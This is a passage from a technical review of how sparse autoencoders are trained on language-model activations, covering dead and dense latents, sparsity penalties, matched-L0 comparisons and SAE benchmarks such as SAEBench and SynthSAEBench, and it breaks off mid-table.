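For example, if $\mathbf{d} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{z} = (0.2, 0.5)$, the code adds 0.8 times $\mathbf{d}$ and gets $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0.5)$. Adding one unit of the decoder vector to the input now raises the pre-activation by one. Training can still change the part of $\mathbf{w}$ at right angles to $\mathbf{d}$, so the encoder can still learn to ignore overlapping concepts. The older approach of forcing the encoder and decoder vectors to be identical also reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

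Brzozowski and Chung tested the constraint on one layer each of Pythia-160M and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, at four values of $\lambda$. In their standard L1 SAEs with 4,096 latents, it cut the share of dead latents from about 20% to almost none. It also worked for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,000 latents. With p-annealing alone, about 27% of the latents were dead, and adding the constraint left almost none.

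The difference between the 20% and the 27% is weak evidence that lower powers kill more latents, because it could easily come from other differences between the measurements. The 20% is a rough figure for the standard SAEs on both models, while the p-annealing experiment used only Pythia and compared annealed SAEs with aligned annealed SAEs, with no L1 SAEs. Death rates also depend on sparsity, and the same range of $\lambda$ need not give the same L0 under the two penalties.

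The evidence is firmer that nearly all the latents survived with the L1 penalty still in place. L1 therefore doesn't inevitably kill a latent whose encoder and decoder match, probably because such a latent activates on inputs that contain its decoder direction. If 2 units of that direction remain to be reconstructed and $\lambda = 1$, the slope of the loss at zero activation is $-4 + 1 = -3$, so training raises the activation. If the latent activates on unrelated inputs, where on average none of its direction remains, the slope is $+1$ and training lowers the activation.

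This is more consistent with the February 2024 account than it first appears. In that account, a latent dies as its encoder weights shrink toward zero on most neurons. The constraint prevents much of this, because a latent with a random decoder vector can't keep the inner product of its encoder and decoder at one while most of its encoder weights go to zero. L1 may well be what finally kills latents, but mainly those whose encoder and decoder don't match.

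### Raising the penalty gradually

Most recipes start with $\lambda$ at zero and raise it during training. For example, suppose a concept has size 2 and a latent's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with its direction, so the latent can reconstruct 0.4 units of the input. Under L1 with $\lambda = 1$, the best activation is zero when this amount is below 0.5, so the latent switches off. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.05, so the latent stays active and the reconstruction error can turn its decoder vector towards the concept.

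The length of this warm-up varies widely:

| SAE | Penalty | Share of training spent raising $\lambda$ | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | L1 | 5% | Under 1% |
| *Aligned Training*, standard SAE | L1 | About 20% | About 20% |
| *SynthSAEBench* | L1 | 33% | No problem reported |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | tanh | 100% | No figure reported |

The second row had a much longer warm-up than the first and far more dead latents, so a gradual start is not enough by itself. Neither of Anthropic's notes compares schedules of different lengths. The January recipe also includes a pre-activation loss and sets the starting offsets so that every latent activates at a target rate. Simon and colleagues point out that such offsets implicitly correct for a large average activation. Any of these could be responsible for fewer dead latents.

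Raising $\lambda$ throughout training has practical drawbacks. In the January recipe, the learning rate falls to zero over the last fifth of training while $\lambda$ rises from 16 to 20, so the SAE becomes less able to adapt as the penalty gets stronger. L0 partway through a run is also a poor predictor of final L0, so researchers can't easily spot a badly chosen coefficient early. The April schedule holds $\lambda$ constant after the first 10,000 of 200,000 steps.

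### How each penalty makes training unstable

The main difficulty with L1 is predicting L0. In April 2024, Anthropic reported cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. This can happen because very weak activations count fully towards L0 but hardly at all towards L1. One of the team's SAEs had 38.7 active latents on average, with activations that summed to 11.6. If 12 of those activations were 0.005 each, switching them off would cut L0 by 31% and L1 by 0.5%.

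*SynthSAEBench* deals with this by adjusting $\lambda$ after each batch. Its controller compares a smoothed L0 with the target and changes $\lambda$ by at most 0.03%, so doubling $\lambda$ takes at least 2,300 steps. When L0 is already moving towards the target, the changes are 100 times smaller, which prevents overshooting.

Lp penalties make training depend more on where it starts. A low power creates the trap at zero described earlier, and in the original work on p-annealing, starting with a low power led to poor local optima. Annealing avoids the trap early on but doesn't remove it, because the slope near zero gets steeper as $p$ falls. A latent that is still weak late in training can therefore get stuck at zero, where a ReLU encoder gives it no gradient to recover. This may be how some of the 27% died, though they could equally have died during the initial L1 phase.

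A direct L0 penalty gives noisy threshold gradients, especially for rare latents. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 appears in only about a third of batches of 4,096 tokens, and its pre-activation falls inside a narrow window around the threshold far less often. If the threshold drifts well above every pre-activation, neither the threshold nor the encoder weights get any gradient, and the latent is dead. A wide window makes this less likely because the threshold can still be lowered when a pre-activation falls just short of it. In Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, the threshold starts at about 1.1 and the window is 2 wide, so pre-activations from about 0.1 to 2.1 can change the threshold.

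How well a remedy for dead latents works also depends on the rest of the training setup. Ghost gradients, which give inactive latents an artificial training signal, were a big improvement on Anthropic's one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. In February 2024, Anthropic found a bug that had treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the loss worse. A month later, after other changes and bug fixes, Anthropic no longer saw a meaningful benefit from several of its earlier remedies, including ghost gradients.

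### Agreement between random seeds

Even a run with few dead latents may not be repeatable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize their similarity. A latent counted as shared if both its encoder and its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. The shared fraction was 42% on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were still easy to interpret, so a single run misses concepts that another would find.

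The choice of sparsity penalty appears to affect how consistent latents are between seeds, and the evidence favours L1. On GPT-2, standard and gated SAEs trained with L1 shared more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This agrees with Delisle and Tan's finding that an L1 term makes the most influential latents of a TopK SAE far more consistent. Paulo and Belrose attribute the low agreement to the many local optima of a non-convex loss. The loss of an L1 SAE is also non-convex when the decoder is learned, but L1 adds no local optima when the decoder is fixed. Lp, tanh and L0 penalties can add them, so they might give lower agreement, though Paulo and Belrose did not test this.

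Aligned training also improved agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds. Brzozowski and Chung measured this for TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 with 65,000 latents and $k = 20$, matching each decoder vector to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE. The aligned SAEs agreed more closely throughout training, and the gap appeared early. They attribute this to the constraint, which leaves fewer ways for the encoder and decoder to vary independently. Having fewer dead latents could also explain part of the improvement. Dead latents may keep nearly random decoder vectors, like the rare latents in Nanda's replication, and random vectors have no close match in another run. Repeating the comparison with only the live latents would separate the two effects.

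## Are dense latents a fault to be penalised?

A dead latent is plainly a waste, but a dense latent contributes to the reconstruction on many inputs, so removing it has a cost. An L0 penalty does nothing to discourage dense latents as such. Write $s_i$ for the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, $M$ for the number of latents and $\bar{s}$ for their average frequency. Averaged over many tokens, the penalty is

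$$\lambda\sum_i s_i = \lambda M\bar{s}$$

An L0 penalty depends only on the sum of the latents' frequencies. Ten latents each active on 1% of tokens add $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$ to L0, as does one latent active on 10%. If the dense latent reduces the reconstruction error more than the ten rarer ones would, training will favour it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in March 2025 and noted that a very similar one applies to TopK, where $k$ fixes the sum of the frequencies.

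A penalty that sums a function of individual activations, such as L1, Lp or tanh, can't by itself distinguish one dense latent from several sparser ones. Ten latents that each activate on 1% of tokens with a value of 5 have the same average L1 as one latent that activates on 10% of tokens with a value of 5. If L1 discourages dense latents, it must do so by penalising large activations rather than frequency. A penalty on density itself has to depend on how often each latent activates over many tokens.

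### How common dense latents are

Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted dense latents in their SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, using about 10 million tokens. Even in the SAEs with the highest L0, fewer than 0.06% of the roughly 131,000 latents were active on more than 10% of tokens. That is fewer than 80 latents, but 70 of them would supply at least 7 of the active latents on an average token, a noticeable part of an L0 of 100.

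JumpReLU SAEs had as many dense latents as TopK SAEs or fewer, and almost no latents were dense in the sparsest SAEs. The finding that gated SAEs have fewer dense latents depends on the cutoff for calling a latent dense. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted latents active on more than 1% of tokens, gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at high L0. Gated SAEs may therefore spread the same activity over more latents that fire moderately often.

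The difficulty of interpreting dense JumpReLU latents lessened as the SAEs became sparser.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* covers a more extreme group, latents active on more than 90% of inputs. These typically made up only 0.02% to 0.04% of an SAE's latents, but they made up 10.18% in one JumpReLU SAE on Pythia. The densest latent in a typical ReLU, p-annealed, gated or JumpReLU SAE was active on at least 99% of inputs, compared with about 60% for TopK. So an L1 penalty does not prevent an SAE from having a latent that is almost always active.

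### The quadratic-frequency penalty

Smith and colleagues' remedy was to add a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. In the notation used here, the penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_i\left(s_i + \frac{s_i^2}{s_0}\right)$$

The first term is ordinary L0. The constant $s_0$ is the frequency at which the second term becomes as large as the first. With $s_0 = 0.1$, ten latents each active on 1% of tokens add a total penalty of $0.11\lambda$, while one latent active on 10% of tokens adds $0.20\lambda$.

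The penalty makes each additional activation more expensive for a latent that is already frequent. Its slope with respect to $s_i$ is $\lambda(1 + 2s_i/s_0)$, which replaces $\lambda$ in the calculation of the best threshold. In the one-latent example, the threshold therefore settles at the square root of this slope. The table gives the result for $\lambda = 1$ and $s_0 = 0.1$, and the last column keeps only the squared term:

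| Latent's frequency | L0 | Quadratic-frequency | Squared term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.32 | 3.16 |

A latent with a true value of 2 stays on if it is active on 10% of tokens but switches off if it is active on half of them. Like the original L0 penalty, this penalty trains only the thresholds, so it cuts off a dense latent's weaker activations without changing the size of the rest.

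The last column shows why Smith and colleagues did not simply penalise squared frequency, which would have saved them from having to choose $s_0$. A rare latent would then pay almost nothing for an extra activation. Its threshold would fall, it would switch on for faint traces of its concept, and it would stop being rare. The same conclusion follows from the identity

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i^2 = \bar{s}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s)$$

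For a given average frequency, minimising the left-hand side minimises the variance, which pushes rare latents to fire more often and common ones to fire less often. This is bad if some concepts are much rarer than others. The linear term in the quadratic-frequency penalty prevents it by keeping a minimum penalty on every activation.

The training code estimates each latent's frequency from the current batch, which is accurate enough for dense latents. A latent with a frequency of 10% is active on about 410 tokens in a batch of 4,096, with a typical relative sampling error of 5%.

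### What the penalty did

Smith and colleagues tested two values of $s_0$, chosen to suppress latents active on more than about 10% of tokens. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents from scratch on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using instruction-tuning data, and compared them with standard JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs.

The penalty removed most of the dense latents. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard L0 penalty, but still compared favourably with gated and TopK SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had worried in *Jumping Ahead* that gated SAEs might already be close to the best reconstruction possible without dense latents, in which case removing these latents from JumpReLU SAEs would have eliminated most of JumpReLU's advantage.

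The results on interpretability were mixed. A plain average of auto-interpretability scores over latents showed no clear pattern, though gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher than the JumpReLU variants. When Smith and colleagues weighted each latent by its frequency, the new penalty tended to do better than the standard one, but gated SAEs seemed to score best at low L0. The weighted score for the new penalty rose with L0 beyond a certain point, while for most SAEs it fell, and they had no good explanation for this. Some frequent latents remained despite the penalty and were interpretable.

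Apart from the missing dense latents, the distribution of frequencies looked much the same as before. This seems reassuring, but the penalty could still have split each dense latent into several less frequent ones. If 70 dense latents each became ten, the 700 new ones would be about 0.5% of the SAE's latents, which would be hard to see in a histogram.

The penalty rewards splitting. Suppose one latent is active on half of all tokens, and the SAE replaces it with ten latents that have the same decoder vector and are each active on a different 5% of tokens. The reconstruction and L0 stay the same, but with $s_0 = 0.1$, the penalty falls from $3\lambda$ to $0.75\lambda$. If the original latent tracked a token's position in its sentence, each replacement might track position only in a certain kind of text. Each would look more specific than the original, but the SAE would describe the language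 model less well.

Smith and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and said it might also be happening in gated SAEs. They were unsure whether their penalty was an improvement, or whether anyone should try to remove dense latents at all. Some dense latents might be faults and others legitimate, and a penalty on frequency doesn't distinguish between them. They had not tested the new SAEs on practical tasks such as steering a model's behaviour, or combined the penalty with other recent improvements.

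A reader of their post objected that the penalty was ad hoc. The reader saw why one would minimise average L0, which relates to the length of the description needed for the activations, but not why the spread of frequencies should matter. One of the researchers replied that ad hoc training methods often work well in machine learning, as long as the evaluation measures the right thing. The reader doubted that auto-interpretability scores measure the right thing. I find the objection persuasive for splitting, which could raise those scores.

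### The case for keeping dense latents

The best evidence that dense latents reflect something in the language model comes from removing what they represent. Sun and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the last layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They then deleted the subspace spanned by the dense latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, as their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

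This rules out the idea that training produces dense latents regardless of the data, but it doesn't show that each dense latent represents a single dense quantity. If a dense latent were a blend of 20 sparse concepts with similar directions, deleting its direction would remove much of what those concepts share, and the dense latent would also fail to return. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy blends of this kind.

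Their second finding is that most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. For each latent, they looked for the partner that gave the highest product of two cosine similarities, one between the encoder vectors and one between the decoder vectors. For a perfectly opposite pair, this is $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. (Two identical latents would also score 1, but they found no such duplicates.)

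We would expect pairs if the language model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative and is rarely zero. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs one latent for each sign. If the quantity is positive on half of all tokens and negative on the other half, each latent is active on half of them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that the best ordinary SAE for encoding a single number has one latent if the number is usually zero, and two opposite latents if it is not. Giving unusual clusters of values their own latents does not help, but a frequency penalty changes the loss and can make these extra latents worthwhile.

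*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an alternative that allows negative activations. In its toy model, one latent replaces an opposite pair, which makes the dictionary simpler. But the merged latent is active on every token in the example above. With $s_0 = 0.1$, the quadratic-frequency penalty would be $11\lambda$ for this latent and $6\lambda$ for the pair, although L0 is one in both cases.

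Opposite pairs can't explain the latents that are active on 99% of inputs, since two latents that are never active together can't both be active on more than half of inputs. A latent that is almost always on may just be adding to the decoder's offset. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper from 2025, reports that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector, which gives this explanation some support. If it is right, removing these latents might do little harm, because a change to the offset could replace their contribution.

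### Why real quantities can look uninterpretable

The same workshop paper reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds learn nearly the same dense subspace, but different individual latents within it. Suppose two quantities are present on every token, such as position in the sentence and the model's confidence in its next prediction. An SAE can align its latents with these two quantities or with two mixtures of them. Either way, two latents are active on each token, so penalising L0 doesn't favour the aligned version. Penalising L0 does favour aligned latents for sparse concepts, because when only one concept is present, aligned latents need one activation and mixed latents need two.

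A dense latent can be hard to interpret even when it belongs to a meaningful subspace. Sun and colleagues make a similar point. This weakens the case for penalising dense latents, because that case rests largely on low interpretability scores for individual latents.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that unstable latents in general, not just dense ones, lie in a stable subspace. The stability of the dense subspace is therefore evidence that its content is real, but not that the content is inherently dense. However, Paulo and Belrose found that many latents that appeared in only one of their SAEs were active more often than those shared by all, so instability does have some link to frequency.

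### What dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues tried to interpret the dense latents in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs and identified six classes. Some in the early layers track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Others respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs rather than function words. Information like this is relevant on almost every token, so there is no reason to expect a language model to represent it sparsely.

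In the last layer, 21 dense latents raise or lower the probability of tokens that start with a particular letter. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. These 21 make up 20% of the layer's dense latents, which implies about 100 in total, or 0.6% of an SAE with 16,384 latents. The highest share in *Jumping Ahead* is a tenth of that, but its SAEs are eight times as wide, so the number of dense latents is similar. We would expect this if the language model determines how many dense latents there are, although the two figures come from different models and layers.

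Another 40% of the dense latents in that layer point largely in directions that have little direct effect on the next-token prediction. Deleting the direction of one such pair changed how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues froze the normalisation step that rescales the activations, so the model seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence through that step. Some other latents in this class had negligible effects.

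One class of dense latents seems to change meaning with the text. One such latent was active on passages about casinos in one document and on passages about healthcare in another. To test whether these latents track the current topic, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the direction of one latent in a pair while the model continued a text. A second language model then judged which of the two latents the continuation matched, using passages on which each had been active. For 11 pairs, the judge found the answer unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same document, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. An ordinary auto-interpretability test draws its examples from many documents, so it would probably give these latents low scores. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the latents have a fixed but very abstract meaning.

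Altogether, they explained less than half of the dense latents, so their results show that many are useful without showing that most are.

Brian Chen and Josh Batson at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion with a cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found plausible interpretations for 6 of its 10 densest latents, including latents for commas, newlines and content words. The transcoder had 30 million latents, enough to split these into more specific ones, so they took the survival of the dense latents as a sign that all ten have some interpretable role. They found no pairs pointing in opposite directions. Even the two latents with the most nearly opposite meanings, for likely and unlikely ends of sentences, had a cosine similarity of only $-0.14$. This doesn't contradict the results for SAEs, because a transcoder's latents represent steps in a computation rather than positions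 along a line.

### Gemma Scope 2's choice

Google DeepMind nevertheless penalised dense latents in *Gemma Scope 2*, its next collection of SAEs. McDougall and colleagues added a separate term for this, alongside the target-L0 penalty described earlier. In the March 2025 experiments, one formula had controlled both overall sparsity and density. With separate terms, researchers can set L0 directly and then decide how strongly to discourage dense latents.

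With an aggressive version of the second term, no latents were active on more than 10% of tokens. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also credits the term with preventing high-frequency latents from forming. McDougall and colleagues explain that JumpReLU makes such a term easy to add, because a latent's frequency is its average contribution to L0. They also support the term by reporting that frequent latents had slightly lower auto-interpretability scores, as in the earlier experiments. But they measured this among the latents that remained and did not compare SAEs trained with and without the term, so it isn't evidence that the term made the SAEs more interpretable.

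Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on the original penalty, on *Gemma Scope 2* and on the paper by Sun and colleagues, which criticises such penalties as ad hoc. Using the penalty is compatible with that criticism if the aim is a convenient tool. Someone tracing how a model reached an answer may prefer not to see the same 50 latents on every token, but a complete account of what the model represents would have a serious gap if it left out position or confidence.

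### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could train JumpReLU SAEs with and without the frequency term, at the same L0 and from several random seeds, and compare how they reconstruct the dense subspace. If dense latents are blends of sparse concepts, the penalised SAEs should reconstruct the subspace about as well, using latents that have distinct directions, recur across seeds and have separate effects on the model's output. If the subspace is dense, the penalised SAEs should either reconstruct it worse or cover it with many nearly parallel latents that differ from seed to seed. Predicting a token's position in its sentence would then take many latents instead of one pair.

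Synthetic data would make the test clearer, because researchers could include both dense quantities and groups of sparse concepts with similar directions. They could then gradually increase the frequency penalty and see whether it separates the sparse concepts before it splits the dense quantities. If it does, a moderate penalty could remove the faulty latents and keep the rest. Otherwise, any penalty strong enough to remove the faulty latents would also split the dense quantities.

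## What makes a comparison of penalties fair

An experiment on dense latents has to compare SAEs at the same L0 because their training losses aren't comparable. The loss includes the penalty, and each penalty has its own scale. In the running example, with a true value of 2 and $\lambda = 1$, the lowest possible loss is 1.75 under L1, 1.38 under the square root, 1.00 under L0 and 0.96 under tanh. Tanh has the lowest loss even though L0 gives a more accurate reconstruction, because tanh(1.96) is slightly less than the L0 penalty of 1.

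Losses aren't comparable across coefficients of the same penalty either. Halving $\lambda$ lowers the L1 loss from 1.75 to 0.94, but 0.75 of that drop comes from the smaller penalty on the same activation and only 0.06 from a better solution. Anthropic made this point about its L1 coefficients in April 2024, and chose among them by how useful the resulting latents were.

Using the same $\lambda$ for every penalty doesn't make a comparison fair. Anthropic's default $\lambda$ was 5 for L1 and 20 for tanh, while Farrell's penalty needed about 0.00005. These values differ partly because the teams scale their data and losses differently.

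### Matching on L0

Researchers therefore sweep $\lambda$ and compare frontiers at matched L0. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues targeted six L0 levels, doubling from 20 to 640, for every type of SAE. TopK SAEs meet these targets by construction, but SAEs trained with a penalty only come close.

Even a small mismatch in L0 can distort a comparison. In Anthropic's April 2024 runs on a one-layer model, cutting L0 from 38.7 to 20.1 doubled the error, so the error was roughly inversely proportional to L0. At that rate, an SAE with an L0 10% below the target has about 12% more error than one at the target, which is enough to hide a real improvement or create a false one.

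Interpolating between points on a frontier can also mislead. If error is inversely proportional to L0, a straight line between runs at 20 and 40 overstates the error at 30 by 12.5%. A TopK SAE trained at exactly 30 would then seem to beat the L1 frontier when it only matches it. Interpolating between the logarithms of error and L0 avoids this. So does adjusting $\lambda$ during training to reach the target L0, which *SynthSAEBench* does to match its SAEs.

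### Where matching on L0 falls short

A plot of error against L0 favours penalties designed to reduce L0, because L1 does little to switch off very weak activations. In August 2024, Anthropic suggested that newer SAEs might have better L0 only because they optimised it more directly. One control is to add a threshold to the L1 SAE after training. Riggs and Brinkmann halved L0 this way with some loss of accuracy, so a comparison with an L1 SAE that has no threshold partly measures the effect of the missing threshold.

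Anthropic checked this by comparing the interpretability of six SAE variants at a given squared error. The variants were trained on a medium-sized language model, and the standard SAE had about 260,000 latents. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku predicted which of two sentences, differing in a single concept, activated a latent. In another, it used examples for two latents to predict which one a new example would activate more. The newer variants beat the standard L1 SAE, so their advantage wasn't just a result of how researchers count latents. The differences among the newer variants were probably too small for these tests to detect.

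The team selected tests whose scores tracked the training loss of standard SAEs, which includes an L1 term, so the selection seems unlikely to have favoured the newer variants.

In the same comparison, tanh SAEs no longer had their earlier problem. They had about as many dense latents as the other variants, and these latents were about equally interpretable. Anthropic's best guess was that its April 2024 training recipe had fixed the problem, but it ran no experiments to isolate the cause.

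L0 can also change when little else does. Anthropic saw L0 fall by 30% after changing width and training length, with almost no change in error. On a frontier with the slope of the one-layer runs, that fall would look like a 31% cut in error at matched L0. Researchers can guard against this by matching width and training length as well as L0, and by reporting a second L0 count that excludes very weak activations.

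### Good reconstruction from wrong latents

Even a perfectly matched comparison can favour the wrong SAE if L0 is too low. Suppose half of all inputs contain only concept A and the other half contain both A and B. Each concept has size 1, and their directions are at right angles. An SAE has two latents but can activate only one per input. If one latent represents A and the other represents B, the error is 1 on half of the inputs, or 0.5 on average. If the second latent instead represents A and B together, the error is zero, but the SAE has no latent for B alone. If the SAE can activate both latents, separate latents for A and B also give zero error.

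The 2025 study *Sparse but Wrong* shows that training exploits this. Its smallest test uses five concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One of them, the shared concept, tends to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved its latents away from it. The latents for the other four concepts each gained a component of the shared concept's direction. This component was negative when the shared concept tended to be absent in the presence of the others.

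A larger test used 50 concepts with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 18, the SAE learned many correct latents, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. Yet the mixed latents reconstructed better, with a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE built from the correct directions. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the wrong SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one. A plot of reconstruction against sparsity would therefore lead researchers to reject the correct SAE.

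This result applies when L0 is below the true value, where the correct SAE has to leave out concepts that are present. For language models, nobody knows the true value. The study proposes judging it indirectly, by how strongly decoder vectors overlap with typical inputs. If each latent stands for one concept, most decoder vectors should be nearly at right angles to any given input, because most concepts are absent from it. Latents that mix concepts overlap with more inputs. In the toy model with 50 concepts, the overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

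For BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers limited to a few latents also worked best at an L0 near 200. Many open SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the agreement between the two measures suggests that they are too sparse, but it doesn't establish 200 as a correct value. At an L0 of 750, the overlaps suggested that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed, so a single L0 may not suit every latent.

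The ranking of methods can also depend on L0, which a comparison at only one L0 would miss. On Gemma, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs behaved similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better on the classification tasks at high L0.

### Averaging interpretability scores

The usual way to score an SAE's interpretability is to sample latents at random and average their auto-interpretability scores. Each latent then has the same weight, however often it is active. Consider two SAEs with 10,000 latents each and the same L0:

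| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse latents | 9,980, each active on 0.4% of tokens | 10,000, each active on 0.5% of tokens |
| Their score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Dense latents | 20, each active on 50% of tokens | None |
| Their score | 0.30 | – |
| L0 | 50 | 50 |
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average weighted by frequency | 0.70 | 0.78 |

A has the higher plain average because only 0.2% of its latents are dense. But on an average token, 10 of A's 50 active latents are dense, so one in five of the active latents is unclear to someone reading them. Weighting each score by how often the latent fires gives A an average of $(40 \times 0.80 + 10 \times 0.30)/50 = 0.70$, which reverses the ranking.

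Smith and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which a small group of an SAE's latents reconstructs the whole input in some uninterpretable way, while far more latents each respond to one particular pair of consecutive tokens. The plain average would be excellent, even though the latents that reconstruct the input are uninterpretable. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages, which ranked SAE types differently in their tests of a frequency penalty.

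The sampling method matters more when scores are weighted by frequency. A uniform random sample of 1,000 latents from SAE A contains two dense latents on average, and about one sample in eight contains none. Drawing latents in proportion to their frequency and taking a plain average of their scores estimates the weighted average much more reliably. Weighting also magnifies any unfairness in the scoring of dense latents, such as those that seem to change meaning with the topic.

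Dead latents don't lower either average. *SAEBench*, for example, samples only live latents, so an SAE with a quarter of its latents dead can score as well as one with none dead. Researchers need to report the share of dead latents separately.

### SAEBench

*SAEBench* compares seven types of SAE. Four are trained with a sparsity penalty: ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, SAEs trained with p-annealing, gated SAEs, and JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 penalty. The other three, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, have no sparsity penalty. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents so that each group has to reconstruct the input by itself.

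Besides loss recovered, absorption and auto-interpretability, the benchmark includes several tests of whether latents separate concepts:

- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a known concept, such as a text's language.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as profession and gender. It deletes the latents most closely tied to gender and checks how well the classifier then identifies professions.
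- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** deletes the latents for one category and checks whether only that category's classifier gets worse.
- **RAVEL** changes one fact through the latents and checks whether related facts survive. For example, the language model should place Paris in Japan but still know that Parisians speak French.

The main results come from SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B:

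| Metric | L1 with ReLU | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | Last | From the top: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing |
| Loss recovered, L0 from 100 to 500 | Behind most | P-annealing also behind; most others about equal |
| Absorption | Last | Matryoshka best; p-annealing better than gated |
| SCR, TPP and RAVEL | Last | Matryoshka generally best at usual levels of L0 |
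| Sparse probing with one latent | Best overall, at L0 above 200 | Small differences between types |

No method does best on every metric, and a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction doesn't guarantee better latents. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of seven on loss recovered at low L0 but did best on most tests of whether latents represent separate concepts. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty did badly on five of the eight metrics but produced the best single-latent classifiers at an L0 that most comparisons leave out.

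### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* generates its data from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions, so it can compare an SAE's latents with the true concepts. The concepts vary in frequency, many are correlated, and about two thirds form hierarchies like *animal*, *dog* and *golden retriever*. An input contains 34 concepts on average. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that a language model also represents more concepts than an SAE has latents.

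The benchmark pairs latents with true concepts one to one and computes MCC, the average cosine similarity between the paired directions. It also computes F1, which measures how accurately each latent detects the concept whose direction it matches best.

The study compares L1, JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit selects latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. The study uses five random seeds at each L0 from 15 to 45, but doesn't include p-annealing or tanh.

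The results broadly agree with *SAEBench*. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close to each other on both. In a version with deeper hierarchies, L1 did poorly on every metric. But when activation sizes varied much more, L1 had the best MCC of all the methods. The study doesn't explain why, and it would be useful to know whether activations in language models vary enough to give L1 the same advantage.

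Matching Pursuit is another reason to be cautious about frontiers, because it had the best reconstruction but poor latents. As the researchers packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, which increases the interference between them, its reconstruction improved further while MCC and F1 fell. The method was using the interference to fit the data without learning the concepts.

Even the best SAEs had an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on the correct labels. These concepts are directions that are added together, as SAEs assume, so a failure of that assumption can't explain the gap.

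Both benchmarks pair the L1 penalty with a ReLU encoder and the L0 penalty with JumpReLU, so they don't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the encoder. Neither benchmark includes the tanh penalty, and no shared test compares it with p-annealing.

### How much noise the benchmarks contain

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of the *SAEBench* evaluations. (Chanin also worked on *SynthSAEBench* and *Sparse but Wrong*, so these three studies are not fully independent.) The simplest check was to score one Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the evaluation's random seed. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, two single scores have to differ by about $3.9s$ before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

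| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

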